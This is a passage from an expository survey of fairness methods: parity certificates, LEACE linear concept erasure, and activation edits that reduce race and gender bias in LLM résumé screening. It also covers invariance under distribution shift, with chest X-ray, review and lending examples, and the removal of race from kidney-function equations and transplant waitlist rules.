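Parikh and colleagues used five kinds of classifier to look for the attribute in representations from newer methods, and no method hid it completely. With marginal invariance, the best classifier for each tabular dataset reached an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.58. On the X-rays, the best classifier reached 0.62 on the edema task and 0.64 on the cardiomegaly task, compared with 0.98 under ordinary training.

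Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, some test will detect a difference, however many tests the data have already passed. Passing more tests therefore does not guarantee that a representation hides the attribute. A guarantee has to cover every model that somebody might build on the representation.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a certificate of this kind. The user chooses the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. The procedure then has four steps.

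1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a representation, then train an adversary to predict A from it.
3. Run the adversary on the second part and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups in how often it predicts A = 1.
4. Release the representation if the whole interval lies within ε of zero. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

One adversary is enough because the parity gap of any yes-or-no prediction, Ŷ, equals |Cov(Ŷ, A)|/Var(A). The model with the largest gap is therefore the one whose predictions covary most strongly with A. If the lender's representation contained only the district, the worst model would predict the group from the district, and its gap would be 0.15/0.25 = 0.60, so no certificate with ε below 0.60 would be justified.

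The guarantee assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible one. If the adversary is too weak, the certificate understates the gap. In tests on three datasets, the method stayed within the researchers' limits on the gap. Six competing methods either exceeded the chosen limit at least 10% of the time or predicted outcomes less well. Earlier certificates also bounded the gap, but users could not choose both the limit and the confidence level.

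The loss in accuracy remains even when demographic parity is certified. If the parity gap is at most ε, the two groups' error rates must still sum to at least the difference in base rates minus ε. With ε = 0.05, the lender's error rates would sum to at least 0.37.

### Erasing what a linear model can read

Linear erasure has a narrower aim, which makes an exact guarantee possible. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that the following statements are equivalent.

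- No linear model can predict A from Z better than a constant guess can, under any convex loss.
- The average of Z is the same in every group.
- Every component of Z has zero covariance with A.

Equal averages are enough because a linear model then does no better than a constant prediction. With a convex loss, replacing each person's score from the model with the average score in their group cannot increase the average loss. If the groups have the same average Z, they also have the same average score, so this replacement gives everyone the same prediction.

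LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the averages with a single formula:

z′ = z − W⁺PW(z − μ).

Here μ is the mean of Z. W rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with A, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all linear edits that achieve the guarantee, including those that add a constant, this edit changes the representation least in mean squared distance. If the attribute has two values, it removes one direction.

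Suppose Z has two uncorrelated components, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose covariances with A are 0.15 and 0.20. These covariances point in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A person with Z = (1, 0) lies 0.6 units along that direction, so LEACE subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.64, −0.48). Applying the same rule to everyone reduces both covariances to zero. LEACE needs group labels in the data used to fit it but, unlike residualising, does not need a new person's group.

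LEACE's guarantee covers only linear models and the data it was fitted on. Suppose a component is always 0 in one group and equally likely to be −1 or 1 in the other. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the component reveals the group. Decision trees recovered the confounder from residualised features for the same reason.

Linear erasure also faces a version of the conflict between the two kinds of invariance. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an attribute that is associated with the task, such as a disease that is more common in group 1. If the edited representation still separates sick from healthy patients on average, the higher share of sick patients in group 1 pulls that group's average towards the sick side. The groups can have the same average only if group 1 patients are shifted towards the healthy side relative to other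 patients with the same diagnosis. A linear model that knows the diagnosis can then recover part of the group information.

In tests on celebrity photographs with 85 pairs of attributes, this leakage remained in all four image models after LEACE. He and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE reduced accuracy and left the tube detectable among images with the same diagnosis. A variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy lost by linear models, with similar leakage within diagnoses. Although a chest tube is not a protected attribute, the same algebra applies to race and sex.

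### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers use language models to screen résumés, and researchers have tried similar edits on these models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the race or gender suggested by the name. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

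Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal representations of four open models. At each layer, they found a direction associated with race or gender by subtracting one group's average representation from the other's. They moved every representation along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The remaining differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

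Deleting the direction instead of moving to the midpoint severely impaired some of the models. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this deletion is the special case of LEACE in which the representation is already standardised, so W has no effect. Real representations may be far from standardised.

The edit also worked when résumés signaled race through a historically Black college instead of a name, although the researchers had found the directions with a separate set of artificial examples. This is good evidence that the edit works on proxies as well as names. The test measures whether matching résumés get equal treatment, but it cannot show whether the model selects better candidates or makes equally many mistakes in each group, because the data do not record how well anyone would have done the job. To make the edit, an employer also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that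 sell models over the internet do not normally provide.

One advantage of erasure is that the employer doesn't need to know which group the model favours. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models and found that the racial gap had changed direction. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. Every model from 2024 onwards either favoured Black applicants or had no significant gap. A fixed bonus for Black applicants, designed to correct the 2023 model, would have increased the 2024 model's bias.

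The employer has to choose which attributes to erase. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Removing race and gender would probably not fix the penalty for disability. The effect of erasing an attribute can also vary by occupation. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), disabling internal features linked to race substantially reduced racial bias for technical jobs but could increase it for manual ones.

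Testing whether hiding gender improves the choice of candidates requires knowing who the best candidates are, which artificial data make possible. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 invented CVs, each with an unbiased suitability score and one biased by gender. They trained models on the biased scores, then checked how many of the 100 best candidates by the unbiased score appeared in each model's top 100. They repeated this with nine ways of turning the biographies into numbers. In some versions they removed names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, and in some they added an adversary with gradient reversal.

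| Biographies | Adversary | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 93% | 40% |
| Original | Yes | 91% | 61% |
| Names, pronouns and titles removed | No | 82% | 66% |
| Names, pronouns and titles removed | Yes | 88% | 69% |

These figures are averages over the nine representations. Editing the text narrowed the gap between men and women more than the adversary did, even though classifiers could still identify gender from the edited biographies 75% to 80% of the time. Adding the adversary to the edited text narrowed the gap for five representations and widened it for four, so Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys consider its effect on fairness inconsistent. However, the combination found more of both the best men and the best women, on average, than editing the text alone.

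Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* that removing gender information from such CVs made selection more even between men and women and identified suitable candidates more accurately. Hiding gender improves accuracy here because the training scores contain label bias. The recall figures in the 2026 study imply that the true top 100 contained 49 men and 51 women, so demographic parity barely reduces accuracy. In the Dutch census data, by contrast, the recorded outcomes differ between the groups, and the researchers treat those records as correct.

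## What invariance guarantees when the population changes

Hiding a protected attribute usually lowers accuracy somewhat on people like those in the training data, but it may help when the model is used on a different population. Suppose a hospital trains a network on chest X-rays in which most of the women have pneumonia and most of the men are healthy. The network can do well by recognising which X-rays are women's, but it will then fail at a hospital where more of the men are ill.

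A distribution shift is a difference between the population a model is trained on and the one it is later applied to. Whether invariance protects against a shift depends on what changes and on the causal graph.

### When only the link between group and outcome changes

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, study tasks like this one, where the disease and the patient's sex both affect the X-ray. They consider the family of populations that have the form

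P_t(X, Y, A) = P(X | Y, A) P(Y) P_t(A | Y).

Only the last factor, the share of women among the sick and among the healthy, varies between populations. The X-rays of sick women have the same distribution in every population, as do those of healthy men, and the same share of patients is ill. A model is risk invariant if its average error is the same in every population of the family.

Equalized odds guarantees risk invariance. Let r(a, y) be the model's average loss among members of group a with outcome y. The X-rays of these people have the same distribution throughout the family, so r(a, y) does not change either. The average loss in population t is

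R_t = Σ_y P(y) [P_t(A = 0 | y) r(0, y) + P_t(A = 1 | y) r(1, y)].

Under equalized odds, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, so r(0, y) and r(1, y) are equal. The two weights in the brackets add up to 1, so the bracketed expression equals that common value whatever the weights are. R_t is therefore the same for every t.

Risk invariance requires r(0, y) = r(1, y) for both outcomes, because otherwise the average would change with the weights. If the model makes yes-or-no predictions and the loss counts errors, this condition is exactly equalized odds. For scores, it is weaker than equalized odds, because two different score distributions can have the same average loss.

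A constant score is also risk invariant, so the property alone does not make a model useful. Makar and D'Amour identify the best risk-invariant model by further assuming that the disease affects the image only through some part of it, X\*, that sex does not affect and that the network can isolate. In a population where sex and pneumonia are unrelated, the rest of the image adds no information about pneumonia beyond X\*, so no model can beat the score P(Y = 1 | X\*). Each risk-invariant model has the same error in every population in the family, so none beats this score in any of them. The score also satisfies equalized odds. The assumption fails if a disease looks different in different groups, as heart conditions do on the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

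The most accurate model in the training population uses sex, so requiring equalized odds lowers accuracy there. The requirement does not lower accuracy when the choice is already limited to models whose accuracy has to hold up across the whole family of populations.

Demographic parity is harder to defend here. Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia, and women are 90% of the sick but 10% of the healthy. Then 79% of the women and 5% of the men have pneumonia. If the best risk-invariant score averages 0.65 for sick patients and 0.15 for healthy ones, it averages 0.55 for women and 0.17 for men. Parity requires the network to close this gap, which it can do only by scoring men higher than women with the same diagnosis. To do that, it has to recognise sex in the image and shift scores in the opposite direction to the correlation between sex and pneumonia. Unless the best risk-invariant score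 has the same average for sick and healthy patients, which would make it of little use, it satisfies parity only where pneumonia and sex are unrelated.

### Detecting pneumonia in new populations

Makar and D'Amour tested this on 21,232 chest X-ray studies of patients who had either confirmed pneumonia or no abnormal finding. They discarded enough healthy women to produce the percentages above. They then built six test populations with the same overall rate of pneumonia. In the one that differed most from the training population, women were 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. A network that used the images only to identify sex would be right 90% of the time in the training population and 10% of the time in this one.

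The network trained in the ordinary way did best on patients like those in the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed. Penalizing marginal differences between men's and women's representations made the network depend on sex in the opposite direction, as the argument about parity predicts. A class-conditional penalty reduced the dependence on sex but did not remove it.

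The fourth method relied on sex the least. It reweights the cases so that sex and pneumonia are unrelated, as in joint balancing, and penalises marginal differences in the reweighted data. It did worse than ordinary training and the class-conditional penalty on patients like those in the training data, but better in the populations that differed most from the training data.

In theory, the class-conditional penalty should have worked as well as the reweighted one. Makar and D'Amour attribute its weaker result to small samples. The network trained on batches of 64 images, and an average batch would contain about 17 women and two men with pneumonia. Two images are too few to estimate a distribution. The reweighted penalty compares all the men in a batch with all the women, but it counts each man with pneumonia 6.6 times, so it can also become unstable when the groups are very unequal. Makar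 and D'Amour suggest comparing the class-conditional penalty on training and validation data, and switching to the reweighted version if the two values differ widely.

Across the four methods, models whose error varied less between populations also came closer to equalized odds, but not to demographic parity. The link between sex and pneumonia was artificial and far stronger than most hospitals would see, so the experiment is better evidence of how the methods behave than of how much a real hospital would gain.

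### The right condition depends on the graph

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the requirement that changing the attribute, along with everything it causes in the input, should not change the prediction for any individual case. They call this counterfactual invariance. For a protected attribute, it is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

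We cannot check this requirement directly, because we never observe the same patient with a different sex. But a predictor that meets it can use only X₀, the part of the input that A does not affect. The causal graph determines how X₀ relates to A in the data, and therefore which kind of invariance the predictor must show.

| Task | Path between X₀ and A | Invariance that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | X₀ ← Y, with Y and A associated. Holding Y fixed closes the path | Class-conditional |
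| Causal, with a hidden common cause C | X₀ → Y ← C → A. Y is a collider, so the path is closed unless Y is held fixed | Marginal |
| Causal, with selection S | X₀ → Y → S ← A. Selection opens the path, and holding Y fixed closes it | Class-conditional |

Selection means that the outcome and the attribute affect who enters the data. A study of heart disease might include everyone who fell ill but only some of the healthy people, and a smaller share of the healthy women than of the healthy men. The result for selection also requires the link between A and Y to be purely spurious, meaning that once we know X₀ and A, the rest of the input adds no information about Y.

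These results help with the earlier dispute about whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the second row of the table and equalized odds in the other two. Neither group condition implies counterfactual fairness, because a model can satisfy the condition for its row and still change its prediction for individuals when their attribute changes.

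Veitch and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new populations with the same causal graph and overall base rate. The counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest error in the training population also has the lowest error of any such predictor in the new one. In an anti-causal task, this holds without further conditions on the link between the protected attribute and Y. In a causal task, the link must be purely spurious, and if it comes from a hidden common cause, the effects of that cause and X₀ on Y must be additive.

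The last condition rules out interactions. Suppose a feature raises the outcome rate by 40 percentage points for people exposed to the hidden cause and has no effect on anyone else. A model trained on a population where half the people are exposed estimates an effect of 20 points, which will be wrong in any population where a different share is exposed.

If the link is not purely spurious, invariance can discard useful information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, which other customers find more helpful. A model that predicts helpfulness and is required to be invariant to enthusiasm must then ignore length, although length would improve its predictions in every population.

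### Tests on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on a language model that classified Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In an artificial anti-causal task, the model predicted each review's score, and the researchers encoded the attribute by altering the words "the" and "a". They then switched the alterations to match the attribute's other value and counted how often the predicted score changed. The class-conditional penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong marginal penalties damaged accuracy.

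Two other tasks used the sentiment of real reviews as the attribute. The causal task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and the anti-causal one was to predict whether the product had the tag "Clothing". Label and sentiment matched in 30% of training cases. When they matched in 80% of test cases, the model with ordinary training did worse than chance on the causal task. Accuracy was most stable with the marginal penalty on the causal task and with the class-conditional penalty on the anti-causal one. To test individual predictions, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than it was without a penalty.

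In a fourth test, the model had to classify pairs of sentences as contradictory, consistent or neutral. Contradictory pairs contain words such as "not" unusually often, and models learn to rely on these words. Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. The class-conditional penalty greatly raised accuracy in the group of pairs where the model did worst and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not help.

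### Is marginal invariance ever preferable?

Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance to class-conditional invariance. Veitch and colleagues' results support this view for X-rays, but it doesn't always hold for causal tasks, as a variant of the lender's population shows.

Consider again the case in which half of each group lives in the district, and suppose the 0.3 comes from differences in family wealth unrelated to address. The blind model's scores already satisfy demographic parity, so a marginal penalty would not change them. But among people who default, 60% of group 1 and 75% of group 0 live in the district. A class-conditional penalty would therefore push the model to stop using the district, even though living there raises the risk of default by the same amount in both groups and does not reveal anybody's race.

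This exception is narrow because most features that lenders and employers use, such as income and education, probably depend on race or sex. When they do, marginal invariance removes real information about the outcome. Parikh and colleagues still allow some uses for it, for example as a weak penalty or when the new population has no labels. They advise against it when base rates differ widely.

Earlier work tried to learn what stays stable by comparing several training populations. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding a representation on which the same final classifier is best in every training population. Veitch and colleagues note that this approach rules out anti-causal tasks, where their own guarantee holds, and that their method needs only one training population. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms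 through Distribution Matching*, report that on many benchmarks researchers have struggled to design any method for unseen populations that consistently beats ordinary training.

### Effective or harmless, but not both

Hiding the attribute is less useful if the population does not change. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, define two properties we might want. Hiding A is effective if the new representation contains no information about A and ordinary training would have kept some. It is harmless if, in the test population, the representation contains as much information about the outcome as the whole input does.

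To prove that no method can have both properties when the training and test populations match, they divide the input into X_D, which the disease causes, and X_A, which group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_D might be the appearance of the lesion and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin. A population is unbiased if X_A does not help to predict the recorded outcome once X_D is known.

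1. Suppose that hiding A is effective. Ordinary training would then have used X_A. Jones and colleagues assume that ordinary training uses only features that help to predict the outcome, so X_A must help, and the training population is biased.
2. Suppose that hiding A is also harmless. A representation that hides A can depend only on X_D, so X_D must predict the outcome as well as X_D and X_A do together. The test population is therefore unbiased.
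3. One population cannot be both biased and unbiased, so the two populations must differ.

The second step does not always hold, because a representation can be independent of A and still depend on X_A. The pneumonia network with the marginal penalty, for example, used X_A to cancel a difference between the groups.

The conclusion still holds, by a shorter argument. If a representation is harmless, we can calculate the best possible score, P(Y = 1 | X), from it. If the representation also has the same distribution in every group, so does that score. Ordinary training that keeps only the information needed to calculate the score would then already hide A, so hiding it deliberately would achieve nothing.

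Real networks keep more information than they need, as Parikh and colleagues' X-ray results showed, so a modeller can remove some surplus information about the group with little loss of accuracy, even when the population stays the same. Jones and colleagues add that hiding A might help a network with too little training data by limiting what it can learn. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the loss of accuracy is.

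### Bias in images, prevalence and labels

Jones and colleagues then trained 660 networks on five sets of medical images: two of chest X-rays, two of skin conditions and one of the retina. The attribute was sex, race, age or skin type, depending on the dataset, which gave 11 dataset-attribute pairs. For each pair, they used four versions of the data, the original and three biased ones. They trained five networks on each version with each of three methods: ordinary training, a marginal adversary and a class-conditional adversary.

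They introduced the biases into one group only.

| Bias | Change to the training data |
|---|---|
| Presentation | Half of the group's sick patients have blurrier images |
| Prevalence | Half of the group's sick patients are missing |
| Labelling | Half of the group's sick patients have the label "healthy" |

When training and test images both came from the original data, the marginal adversary did not raise accuracy in either group for any pairing, and often lowered it. This agrees with the theorem.

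The researchers next trained on the biased versions and tested on the original data, a setting in which hiding the attribute should help. It helped only with presentation bias, and only when the network could easily predict the group from the image. In those cases, accuracy rose for the group with the blurred images and stayed about the same for the other. Hiding the attribute brought little benefit with prevalence or labelling bias. The class-conditional adversary showed the same pattern.

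Under every kind of bias, the effect of hiding the group depended on how easily a classifier could predict it from the image. When the group was hard to predict, hiding it substantially lowered accuracy in both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that in this case the features that reveal the group are entangled with those that reveal the disease, so an adversary cannot remove one without damaging the other. When the group is easy to predict, an ordinary network is also more likely to use it as a shortcut, so there is more for the adversary to fix.

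The prevalence bias and pneumonia experiments both changed how common the disease was in one group, but the change was smaller for prevalence bias, which may explain its weak result. If 30% of a group is ill, removing half of the sick patients lowers the rate to 18%, whereas the pneumonia data had rates of 79% and 5%. An ordinary network can gain much less from the milder association, so it loses less when the association disappears, and the harm from hiding the attribute can easily exceed the benefit.

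Jones and colleagues treat the original images as unbiased, although hospitals may have mislabelled some of them in ways that depend on the group. They acknowledge that injected biases are simpler than real ones. Testing on real bias is difficult because it requires an unbiased dataset, and researchers who had one could train their model on it instead.

### When base rates change in each group

Makar and D'Amour's family keeps the overall base rate fixed, so if the groups stay the same size, a disease can become more common among men only if it becomes less common among women. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, let each group's base rate change separately and assume only that P(X | Y, A) stays the same.

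Equalized odds still holds after this shift, because it depends only on the distribution of features among people with a given outcome and group, which has not changed. The average error may still change. If a model makes mistakes more often on sick patients than on healthy ones, its overall error rate will rise when more patients are sick.

Demographic parity usually does not hold after the population changes. Let t be the share of a group's sick patients that the model flags, f the share of its healthy patients that the model flags, and b the group's base rate. The model flags a share bt + (1 − b)f of the group. If both groups have t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and a base rate of 30%, it flags 38% of each. If the base rate in one group rises to 50%, the model flags 50% of that group and still 38% of the other.

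A model that satisfies parity before the shift also satisfies it afterwards only if

(b₁′ − b₁)(t₁ − f₁) = (b₀′ − b₀)(t₀ − f₀),

where b′ is the new base rate. For a model that is better than guessing in both groups, this would be a coincidence unless neither base rate moved. The meaning of a positive prediction drifts too. In the example, 63% of the flagged patients in each group were ill before the shift, and afterwards the figure is 80% in the group whose base rate rose.

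In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 no matter how far the base rates moved, while the parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. In a similar test, Parikh and colleagues trained models on tabular data in which the groups had equal base rates, then removed positive cases from one group's test data. With marginal invariance, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

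Both tests keep P(X | Y, A) fixed by design, so they confirm the algebra but give little evidence of how often real populations change in this way. One of Parikh and colleagues' examples is doubtful. They suggest that a disease may become more common in one group because new diagnostic criteria fit that group better. But the new criteria would probably also include milder cases, whose X-rays look different, and equalized odds could then fail.

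A modeller who needs demographic parity can restore it after the shift without any new outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan's method estimates each group's new base rate from the features of new, unlabelled cases. It then corrects the scores with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

A patient with a score of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. If the base rate in the patient's group rises from 30% to 50%, the odds rise to 0.58 and the score to 0.37. The method's last step is to set a separate cut-off for each group so that the model flags the same share of both groups.

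On the Adult dataset, with base rates of 15% and 40% in the new population, this reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. On simulated data, it raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. The correction itself barely reduced the parity gap there, since separate cut-offs on the uncorrected scores left a parity gap of 0.023, compared with 0.020 for the full method. The modeller also has to know every new person's group.

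### The lender after people move

Default does not cause people to live in the district, so the lender's task is causal and its population is likely to shift in another way. People may move while the default rate for each combination of district and race stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where P(X, A) changes but P(Y | X, A) does not. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two areas with different shares of women among loan applicants, where applicants with the same features and sex are equally likely to repay in both areas.

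Equalized odds is not guaranteed to hold under this shift. On a German credit dataset, Rezaei and colleagues tested two methods that make the model recognise good borrowers of each sex equally often in the training data. In the new population, the gap in this rate between the sexes tended to grow with the size of the shift. Their own method trains the model against the worst outcomes consistent with the training data. It needs the features and group of people in the new population, but not their outcomes.

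Suppose the lender's two groups spread out until half of each lives in the district, and the lender keeps using its old models. Among members of group 0 who default, the share living in the district rises from 43% to 75%, so P(X | Y, A) has changed and Makar and D'Amour's result does not apply. The blind model is off by 6 percentage points for applicants who live where their group used to be common and by 24 points for the rest, whose share of all applicants rises from 20% to 50%. This raises the mean squared error that the blind model adds to the full model's from 0.0144 to 0.0306.

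The averaged model is off by 15 points for every applicant, wherever they live, so its added error stays at 0.0225.

| Share of each group living where the other group used to be common | Blind | Averaged | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the training population) | 0.0144 | 0.0225 | 0.0505 |
| 35% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0415 |
| 50% (district and race unrelated) | 0.0306 | 0.0225 | 0.0325 |
| 80% (the pattern reversed) | 0.0468 | 0.0225 | 0.0145 |

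The averaged model becomes the more accurate of the two once more than 35% of each group lives where the other group used to be common. Similarly, averaging improved Landeiro and Culotta's text classifiers only when the association with the confounder had changed. The constant does best if the pattern reverses completely, because most of group 1 then lives in the safer area and most applicants' risks are close to 35%.

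The averaged model is stable because it makes the predictions that a blind model would learn in a population where district and race are unrelated. Makar and D'Amour's best risk-invariant score is likewise the most accurate model in a population where sex and pneumonia are unrelated. A lender that can collect new outcomes could get the averaged model's predictions by retraining the blind model after people have moved.

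The averaged model is not fully risk invariant. Its total squared error rises from 0.1995 to 0.2175 because the new population contains more people whose outcomes are hard to predict even with full information. Its added error stays fixed only while the default rates for each combination of district and race stay the same. If the wealth gap behind the 0.3 closed, for instance, even the full model would no longer be accurate.

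| Graph | What changes | What the modeller can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | The link between A and Y, with the overall base rate fixed | A model that satisfies equalized odds keeps the same average error |
| Anti-causal | Each group's base rate | Equalized odds survives, but average error may change and parity usually fails |
| Causal, hidden common cause, purely spurious link, additive effect | The distribution of the common cause, with the overall base rate fixed | The best counterfactually invariant predictor stays the best of its kind, and it satisfies marginal invariance |
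| Causal, selection, purely spurious link | The rule that selects cases, with the overall base rate fixed | The same, but with class-conditional invariance |
| Causal, as in the lending example | Where each group lives | The averaged model's added error stays the same, but equalized odds may fail |
| Any | Nothing | Hiding A cannot be both effective and harmless |

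## Race in medical risk equations

Doctors in the United States have long used equations that take a patient's race as an input. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from these tools. For some of these equations, we can now see what happened to patients after race was removed. Whether removing race helped them depends on what race stood for in the equation and on whether the recorded outcome was accurate or biased.

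### The race term in kidney tests

Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product, out of the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from a patient's creatinine level, age and sex. The estimate, called eGFR, falls as the kidneys fail. The widely used 2009 CKD-EPI equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) attributes this number to researchers' conjecture that Black Americans had more muscle on average. Because muscle produces creatinine, a high creatinine level would then be a weaker sign of kidney disease in a Black patient. An earlier equation had included a race term since 1999. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test…* (2026) traces that term to studies with few Black patients and a false theory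 about creatinine.

This task is anti-causal because the equation estimates filtration from creatinine, which filtration affects. Muscle and other things unrelated to the kidneys also affect creatinine. The race term stood in for those other influences and was meant to correct the measurement, much as subtracting the effect of age corrected the symptom score in an earlier example. But age was a cause of the symptoms, whereas race was only a rough proxy for muscle, so the equation gave thin and muscular Black patients the same 16% increase.

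The outcome data were fairly reliable, because the researchers who fitted the equation could compare its estimates with measured kidney filtration. Label bias is therefore a weaker objection to this equation than to models trained on arrest records. The doubts are about who took part in the studies and whether the average among Black participants applied to other Black patients.

Deleting the race multiplier from the existing equation would have given every patient the estimate for a non-Black patient. The alternative was to refit the equation without race, and in 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation of this kind. It is a blind model in the sense used earlier, so if creatinine does relate to filtration differently in Black and non-Black patients, the error is divided between the two groups.

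Evidence suggests that removing race from equations that estimate kidney filtration can make them less accurate. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which race-free equations underestimated filtration more in Black patients than in white ones. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) cites an analysis in which many race-free equations misclassified more patients than equations with race. The exception used blood levels of cystatin C instead of creatinine. Cystatin C is a better marker, so the equation did not need race as a correction.

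Accuracy also depends on what a doctor wants the number to predict. According to Khor and colleagues, removing race makes the gap between Black and white patients' risks of kidney failure and death look smaller. They consider this a drawback because it could draw attention away from the disparity. It could equally be an advantage. If a given eGFR corresponds to more similar risks in both groups, a doctor who uses it to decide who needs a specialist will treat patients with similar prospects more alike.

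### Diagnoses and drug doses

The new equation has changed diagnoses less than the size of the old multiplier might suggest. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification in a Multiethnic European Population* (2026) applied both equations to 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. Estimates fell for participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and rose marginally for the other groups. Kidney disease was modestly more common among people of African ancestry under the new equation, but the two equations classified nearly everyone the same way, with agreement between 0.94 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of these people were probably too far from the cut-off for a shift in their estimate to change the diagnosis.

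"Black" also means different things in different studies. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025) notes that the Black participants in the data used to develop the American equation were African Americans, while a European consortium recruited its Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. A multiplier estimated in one of these populations may not be accurate in another.

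Removing race from kidney function equations can harm Black patients when a lower estimate restricts their treatment. Doctors avoid some drugs, or lower the dose, when the kidneys are weak. Manski and colleagues cite evidence that adjusting for race had increased the use of metformin, a diabetes drug, among Black patients whom doctors would otherwise have considered ineligible. They also report warnings that race-free estimates could lead to lower doses of chemotherapy and more rejections of prospective Black kidney donors. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations on Antidiabetics Among Black Patients* (2025) examined the race-free 2021 equation in 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, and found a minimal effect on diabetes drug doses and eligibility.

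Adoption of race-free equations is still incomplete. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in medication decisions. In October, *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reported that health systems had adopted the 2021 equation unevenly.

### Giving back waiting time

The multiplier mattered most on the waiting list for kidney transplants. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, patients in the United States can start accruing waiting time once their eGFR falls to 20, and time on the list raises their priority. A Black patient whose eGFR was 18 without the multiplier had an eGFR of 20.9 with it, and could not start accruing time until the unmultiplied figure fell to about 17.3.

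The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, required race-free estimates for new registrations from July 2022. In January 2023 it also began correcting waiting times for Black candidates already on the list. According to the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), a hospital must document that a candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it. The network then backdates the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test.

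Khazanchi and colleagues published the largest evaluation in March 2026. According to HealthDay, it covered 181,314 transplant candidates, of whom 31.1% were Black. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received credit for 51,061 years, or about 2.4 years each. The median was lower, at 1.7 years, because a few people gained much more than the rest. For comparison, the average wait for a kidney is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

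The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy began. The rate for Black candidates rose immediately by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then levelled off, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. By the end of the study, 7,484 of the people with credits had received a kidney. ConsultantLive reports that transplants from living donors did not change significantly. This supports the policy as the explanation, because living donors usually give to a particular person, regardless of waiting time.

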